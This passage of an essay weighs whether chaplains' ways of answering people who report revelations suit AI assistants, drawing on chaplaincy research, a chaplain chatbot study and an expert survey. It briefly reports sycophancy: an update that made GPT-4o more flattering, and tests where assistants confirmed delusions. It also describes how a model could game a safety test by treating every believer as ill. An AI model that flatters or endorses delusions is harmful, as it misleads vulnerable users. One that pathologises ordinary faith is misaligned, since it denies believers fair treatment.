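The scoring needs as much care as the conversations. In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies were rated as following the company's policy, compared with 27% for the previous version. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Both results are encouraging, but all of the conversations were about mental health, so a model could do well on such a test by treating every voice as a symptom.

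A fair test of an assistant would include as many healthy believers as people with delusions, and would report two error rates: how often the assistant endorsed a delusion or helped with a dangerous plan, and how often it treated ordinary faith as illness. A developer that published only the first rate could lower it by having the assistant refer every user who mentioned God's voice to a psychiatrist.

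## Where the comparison with chaplains fails

Rules that tell an assistant to ask before interpreting, or to leave open whether God spoke, borrow from chaplains and clinicians. The case for borrowing is an argument from analogy:

1. These practices help people who report revelations.
2. An assistant has, or developers can give it, whatever makes the practices work.
3. An assistant's position adds no serious new harm.
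4. So assistants should adopt the practices.

The argument for borrowing from chaplains may justify some practices and not others, because a premise can hold for one practice and fail for another. For example, an AI assistant can ask someone about their plans, which takes only words, but it can't sit with them in silence, because that requires being physically present.

### Do the practices help?

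Most research on chaplains describes what they do. A review, *Can Outcome Research Respect the Integrity of Chaplaincy?* (2019), found only 22 studies that measured how patients or relatives fared. Satisfaction was the most common measure, and nine studies found that people visited by a chaplain were more satisfied with their care. Four found better quality of life and three found less anxiety. Most of the samples were small, and it was often unclear what the chaplain had done.

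In a typical study, *Relationship between chaplain visits and patient satisfaction* (2015), patients who had seen a chaplain rated their hospital stay higher on two standard US surveys. Such ratings would be a poor guide to how to respond to a reported revelation, because a man whose chaplain agreed that he was the Messiah might give the visit the highest rating. Developers who train assistants on users' ratings face the same problem.

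Satisfaction may not even reflect how patients feel. Mascaro, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *A randomized controlled trial of a compassion-centered spiritual health intervention*, found no clear link between patients' ratings of their time with a chaplain and their depression scores afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned 16 trainee chaplains in one US hospital network to learn a compassion-based method either early or late in their training year. Patients whose chaplains had already learned the method scored 4.1 on a 21-point depression scale, compared with 6.1 for the other patients, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Every patient saw a chaplain, so the trial can't show that either kind of visit was better than none.

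*Healthcare Chaplaincy for Geriatric Patients* (Desmet, Dezutter and colleagues, 2024) included people who saw no chaplain. The researchers interviewed 416 older patients in three Belgian hospitals, 148 of whom then had a conversation of at least 15 minutes with a chaplain. A day or two later, anxiety, hope and peace had improved in this group compared with the others, but faith and the sense of meaning in life had not.

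The Belgian patients who saw a chaplain were more anxious to begin with, because staff referred those who seemed to need help. Unusually anxious people often become somewhat calmer within a few days anyway. The interviewers also made about half of the referrals themselves, so they often knew which patients they had referred when they measured the results. And the study excluded patients with severe mental health problems, an important group for questions about voices and visions.

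In *Outcome Studies in the Field of Pastoral Counselling*, Sipos, Török and colleagues (2025) looked for a meta-analysis of pastoral counselling, which would pool the results of many studies, and found none. They also complain that researchers often treat trained carers, trainees and volunteers as equally competent.

Some research does involve psychiatric patients. For *Service user views of spiritual and pastoral care (chaplaincy)*, Raffay, Wood and Todd (2016) interviewed people who used a large NHS mental health trust about the quality of its chaplaincy and the changes they wanted. Their answers are useful to anyone running such a service, but they are opinions about care, not measurements of its effects. The Geneva trial of spiritual assessment, which had a control group of patients with psychotic disorders, found no effect on its two main outcomes.

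None of these studies compared different replies to someone who says God has spoken, so the case for suspending judgment rests mainly on professional consensus. That consensus is some evidence, because chaplains see how people react to what they say. But they may not find out what happens later, such as whether a patient gave away his house, especially if they meet him only once. In the Belgian study, 123 of the 148 conversations were first meetings.

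Some chaplains object to measuring results at all. They value being present without an agenda, and fear that a focus on outcomes turns a person into a problem to fix. Others reply that every chaplain interprets a patient's situation and tries to do some good, so it is better to state that aim and check whether they achieve it. The objection doesn't excuse developers from measuring results, because even if a chaplain's company is good in itself, nobody has shown the same of a chatbot's.

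A few of the practices don't need outcome research to justify them. An assistant should admit that it doesn't know whether God spoke, because that is the truth. It should ask a man with diabetes whether he is still taking insulin, because stopping could kill him. But asking what a vision was like, or reflecting someone's feelings back to them, is only plausibly helpful and hasn't been proven to work.

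### Eighteen chaplains build chatbots

In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026), Wester, Cox and colleagues asked 18 university chaplains from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to build chatbots and talk about what was missing. The chaplains used an OpenAI tool that turns written instructions into a customised version of ChatGPT. Each made one chatbot for students in general and three for fictional students: Maya, whose sense of identity was changing; Leo, who was grieving; and Samira, who wanted support with her faith. They then typed in messages as a student might. The researchers grouped the chaplains' comments under the themes of listening, connecting, carrying and wanting.

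Several chaplains said they mostly listen, especially at the start, and that students can see them listening. One said he could heal someone just by being present in silence. The chatbots answered every message immediately and at length. Another chaplain complained that a chatbot answered "I recently lost my mother" with 300 words.

The chaplains connect with students partly through things that never appear in a transcript, such as facial expressions, where they sit and what is on the table. One wears a pride ribbon to show that everyone is welcome. During the pandemic, another kept offering to meet in person, and students were surprised and grateful.

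The researchers used "carrying" to mean taking on part of someone's worry and taking responsibility for what one tells them. One chaplain said he could have read a student a chatbot's advice on finding meaning, and it would have been correct. But he thought the student would have been disappointed, because the advice would mean more from someone who had struggled with the question himself.

The last theme, wanting, was about eagerness. Chaplains try not to push a conversation in any particular direction, but the chatbots kept asking for more information and offering more advice.

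Some of these faults are easy to fix. The chaplains had about five minutes for each chatbot and little experience with ChatGPT. Better instructions might have produced shorter replies and fewer questions, but they couldn't have put a second person in the room. No student used the chatbots, so the study can't show whether students would have found the same things lacking as the chaplains did. One chaplain said, though, that some young people had talked to Snapchat's chatbot before coming to her, and that it seemed to help some of them.

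Silence is harder for an assistant to imitate than brevity. An assistant can write "Take your time", but it does nothing until the next message arrives, so the user isn't sharing the silence with anyone. It also depends on the user to start the conversation. Jack, the psychiatric patient whom Guest Lowery visited every day until he spoke, probably would not have started one.

Other psychiatric patients also want chaplains to come to them. For *Mind and Spirit. Chaplaincy and Spiritual Care in Inpatient Psychiatry*, Diamantis, Miles-Marsh and Stowell (2022) interviewed ten patients and ten staff on acute wards. One of their themes was "an incarnational, embodied service". A 33-year-old patient wished that chaplains would wander around the wards.

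Chaplains may help patients largely through their words, which an assistant can also produce. Mascaro and colleagues recorded the visits in their trial and found that chaplains trained in the new method used more confident, inclusive language, which typically has more "we" and "you" and less "I". Patients whose chaplains talked like this tended to be less depressed. But the evidence that the wording explained the benefit was weak, and the audio recordings could not capture gestures or expressions.

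This style could also be dangerous in an assistant. "We can get through this" is a kind thing to say to a frightened patient, but a woman who thinks she is a prophet could take a confident "we" to mean that the assistant has joined her mission.

### What experts in spiritual care think

Winiger, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, surveyed chaplains, managers, academics and specialists in the ethics and theology of technology. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The first round had 102 panellists and the second had 83. These were some of their views:

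| Statement | Round | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effective spiritual care requires a carer with human consciousness | First | 88% |
| Human presence gives care a depth that AI cannot replicate | Second | 94.9% |
| AI should only support care, with final responsibility resting with a human | Second | 94.9% |
| AI may provide simple or routine care independently | Second | 71.4% |
| Care should be judged by its benefit to the patient, not by whether the carer is human | Second | 60.3% |
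| The use of AI must be based on evidence of safety and effectiveness | Second | 100% |

Given the response counts, at least 35 panellists must have agreed both that human presence adds something AI cannot replicate and that benefit to the patient is what counts. These views fit together if human presence is what benefits patients, but that is a causal claim, which a survey of opinions can't test. If patients did just as well with a chatbot, these panellists would have to decide how much human presence still mattered.

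The panel included no one chosen to speak as a patient. Most members worked in spiritual care, and people in any profession have a reason to believe a machine can't do their job. But more members thought AI's benefits in spiritual care outweighed its risks (45.8%) than thought the reverse (14.5%), and 62.5% of those who gave a view expected AI to be able to help with direct patient contact in future.

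Neither the Nordic study nor the Delphi survey tested replies to reported revelations. Samira's profile came closest, but one chaplain who wrote a test message for her asked about forgiving an alcoholic father. Both studies are good evidence of what chaplains value, but they don't show how much of it a person needs after hearing a voice.

### Information, belonging and responsibility

An assistant usually has only what a person types. A hospital chaplain can see that a patient is talking too fast and hasn't touched his lunch. The chaplain can also ask the night nurse how long he slept, and ask his wife whether he talked about a mission before last week.

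The assistant can partly make up for this by asking specific questions. "When did you go to bed last night, and when did you get up?" is more useful than "How are you sleeping?", and the assistant can ask again two days later and compare the answers. It can also suggest that his wife join the conversation. But he decides whether to answer truthfully and whether to invite her, and his judgment may be failing.

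Hospital chaplains also work with colleagues who can intervene. If a patient describes a plan to hurt his brother, the chaplain can tell a nurse within minutes. An assistant can urge the user to call for help, but it often can't alert anyone itself.

Developers could let adults choose, while they are well, an emergency contact for the assistant to alert. OpenAI introduced similar alerts for parents of teenagers in 2025. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask the assistant to alert her sister if she seems to be becoming manic. She should be able to change the contact, because relatives can be abusive. The system would sometimes raise false alarms, but the sister could check in person within hours.

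An AI assistant has no good substitute for belonging to a tradition. An imam can speak as a Muslim when he tells a worshipper what Muslims believe about dreams, and other Muslims can correct him if he gets it wrong. An assistant may have processed far more Islamic texts than he has read, but it doesn't belong to any community and can't honestly say it will pray about the matter. It can say whose teaching it is describing and suggest someone to ask.

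One of the Nordic chaplains thought responsibility was the big issue, because a chatbot can give any kind of information without being held accountable for it. A chaplain who praises a man's decision to stop taking insulin may lose his job if the man dies, and he will probably remember the man for the rest of his life. An AI model that gave the same praise would have no job to lose and might not remember the man.

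Defenders of assistants can reply that users need someone to find and correct a mistake, not someone to suffer for it, and that a company has more money for this than a chaplain does. Chaplains' accountability is also patchy, since in Britain they don't have to register. The reply is fair for systematic errors but less convincing for a single conversation, because probably nobody at the company has read it, so nobody who knows the user's situation is answerable for the advice.

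Almost all of the Delphi panel wanted a human to have final responsibility, and a private chat with an assistant doesn't meet that standard. Developers could get closer by naming a senior person responsible for religious and mental health conversations, giving users and relatives a way to complain, and paying outside chaplains and psychiatrists to review conversations that users agree to share.

### New harms

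A spiritual director can refuse to exchange messages every day, and a chaplain leaves after a visit, but an assistant is available all night. This helps a frightened person with nobody to call. An elated person, however, may tell the same story over and over before morning, adding details and losing doubts. Open questions that suit a half-hour visit may be harmful in a conversation that never has to end. After the second or third retelling, an assistant could stop exploring the story and suggest sleep, although the user could still start again in a new chat.

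Chaplains and AI companies also have different financial incentives. A hospital chaplain earns the same whether or not a patient wants another visit, while an AI company needs people to keep using its product. One of the Nordic chaplains noticed that ChatGPT "always wants you to continue". But every reply costs the company money, and a subscriber who chats all night may be unprofitable, so the greater danger is that the company will train its assistant to please people so that they return. Spiritual directors who charge fees have a similar motive but far fewer clients. Developers could reduce the danger by leaving users' ratings of religious conversations out of training.

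Small faults in an AI assistant become large ones because so many people use it. Chaplains in the hospital network that Mascaro and colleagues studied hold about 73,000 consultations a year on all subjects. If 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users reported a revelation in a given week, there would be 80,000 reports that week, more than the chaplains' consultations for the whole year. Nobody has published the actual number of such reports.

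If one chaplain habitually endorses prophecies, the chaplain on the next ward probably doesn't, but a fault in a popular assistant affects everyone who uses it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and a huge number of people used it before the company withdrew it a few days later.

Even good advice can cause problems when one company gives it to millions of people. If they all hear that they should sleep on a calling and discuss it with a friend, this could come to seem like the normal way to respond to God, even in traditions that expect immediate obedience. An assistant that advises waiting should therefore give the risk as its reason, and should not present waiting as a test of whether the message is genuine.

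Conversations with assistants are also less private than many users assume. The company stores them, and its staff may read some. The chaplains also worried that ChatGPT remembers what people enter and offers no guaranteed "code of silence". In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stood for several months. A chaplain's duty of confidentiality has limits too, but the chaplain can explain them before the patient says anything risky. An assistant that asks someone to describe a vision is inviting them to put their religion, and perhaps an illness, on record, so it should be able to say plainly who might see the conversation.

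Finally, some users mistake the assistant itself for the sacred voice. This mistake is hard to make with a chaplain, who is visibly human. An assistant has no visible body, answers at any hour and can quote scripture from many religions, which is closer to how many people imagine a god.

Making an assistant more like a chaplain could therefore make it more dangerous. Wester and colleagues want designers to explore how chatbots can become better attuned to people, for example by leaving room for silence. Developers could also add a gentle voice and a long memory of the user's troubles. These features might comfort a lonely student, but they would help convince a man who already suspects that the assistant is an angel that he is right. When a user reports a revelation, an assistant is safer if it seems a little less present than a chaplain would.

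### What assistants can offer

Many people who hear a voice or feel called have no chaplain to tell. About two-thirds of US hospitals employ one, according to Mascaro and colleagues, but most people who report revelations are not in hospital. Within hospitals, staff bias makes marginalised patients less likely to be referred to a chaplain, according to one participant in the study by Bezabih and colleagues.

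Some people may also find it easier to tell a machine about these experiences. Wester and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots encouraged people to disclose more about themselves, and that users of the companion chatbot Replika found it accepting and non-judgmental. Someone who is ashamed of hearing a voice might type about it months before mentioning it to a doctor. This helps if they eventually talk to a person, as did the students who talked to Snapchat's chatbot and then saw a chaplain. But a chatbot comforting enough to replace the doctor could delay treatment.

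Regular contact may matter as well. Desmet and colleagues describe an earlier study in which older people in residential care became less depressed during six months of weekly visits from a chaplain. Three months after the visits stopped, their depression scores had risen again. An assistant can talk with someone every week indefinitely, which few chaplains have time to do, but nobody has shown that its company has the same effect.

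Developers can also correct an assistant everywhere at once. A better way of replying to frightened believers might take years to spread through chaplains' training, but a company could introduce it in every conversation within a day. The company can spread a mistake equally fast, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so it needs to test each change first. The Delphi panel unanimously wanted evidence of safety and effectiveness before anyone uses AI in spiritual care. People already use these assistants, but developers can still require that evidence for every update.

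The best reply to the whole objection is that an assistant has to respond somehow when a user writes that God has spoken, since even a refusal is a response. Developers are therefore choosing between a chaplain's questions and some other reply, such as flattery or a warning about mental illness. To justify the questions, they need good reason to think the alternatives are worse, not proof that an assistant is as good as a chaplain. The tests in which assistants confirmed people's delusions give them some reason to think so.

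This reply supports a much narrower conclusion than the original argument did. It gives developers a reason to borrow a chaplain's way of asking questions when a user brings up a revelation, but it doesn't justify a company advertising its assistant as a spiritual carer or a hospital replacing its chaplains with one.

AI can also help people reach a human carer. A participant in the study by Bezabih and colleagues described a hospital system that analyses patients' messages, identifies patients who may need spiritual care and refers them to chaplains. A chaplain then visits the patient, so the software doesn't need to provide companionship. The hospital should still tell patients that a program is reading their messages for this purpose.

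### Which practices transfer

The practices that need only words and honesty transfer best to an assistant. Others need a substitute, usually a weaker one, and a few don't transfer at all.

| Chaplains' or clinicians' practice | Does it transfer? | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what an experience was like before interpreting it | Yes | Ask one short question at a time |
| Leave open whether God spoke | Yes | Say it doesn't know, but correct claims that it is divine itself |
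| Ask about commands and plans | Yes | Discuss the plan on its merits |
| Avoid imposing a belief | Yes | Say whose teaching it is describing |
| Notice changes in sleep and mood | With a substitute | Ask about specific times and ask again later |
| Talk to relatives | With a substitute | Invite the user to bring someone into the conversation |
| Alert the care team | With a substitute | Give emergency numbers and use a contact chosen in advance |
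| Limit the length and frequency of meetings | With a substitute | Stop exploring a story that the user keeps repeating |
| Take cases to supervision | With a substitute | Developers can have outside experts review conversations |
| Sit with someone in silence | No | Keep replies short and suggest company |
| Speak as a fellow believer | No | Help the user find one |
| Confirm a calling for a community | No | Explain how the community decides |

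Prayer falls between these groups, because an assistant can help someone write a prayer but can't pray with them.

Sacraments are a clearer case. Among the Delphi panellists who gave a view, 86.8% agreed that AI must not perform them or lead rituals. Fewer, 70.8%, thought that such a ritual would be invalid or inappropriate, and the panel's answers varied too much to count as a consensus. A developer can adopt the rule without settling that theological question. If a dying man asks for absolution, the assistant should tell him that it can't absolve him, and should help him reach a priest quickly.
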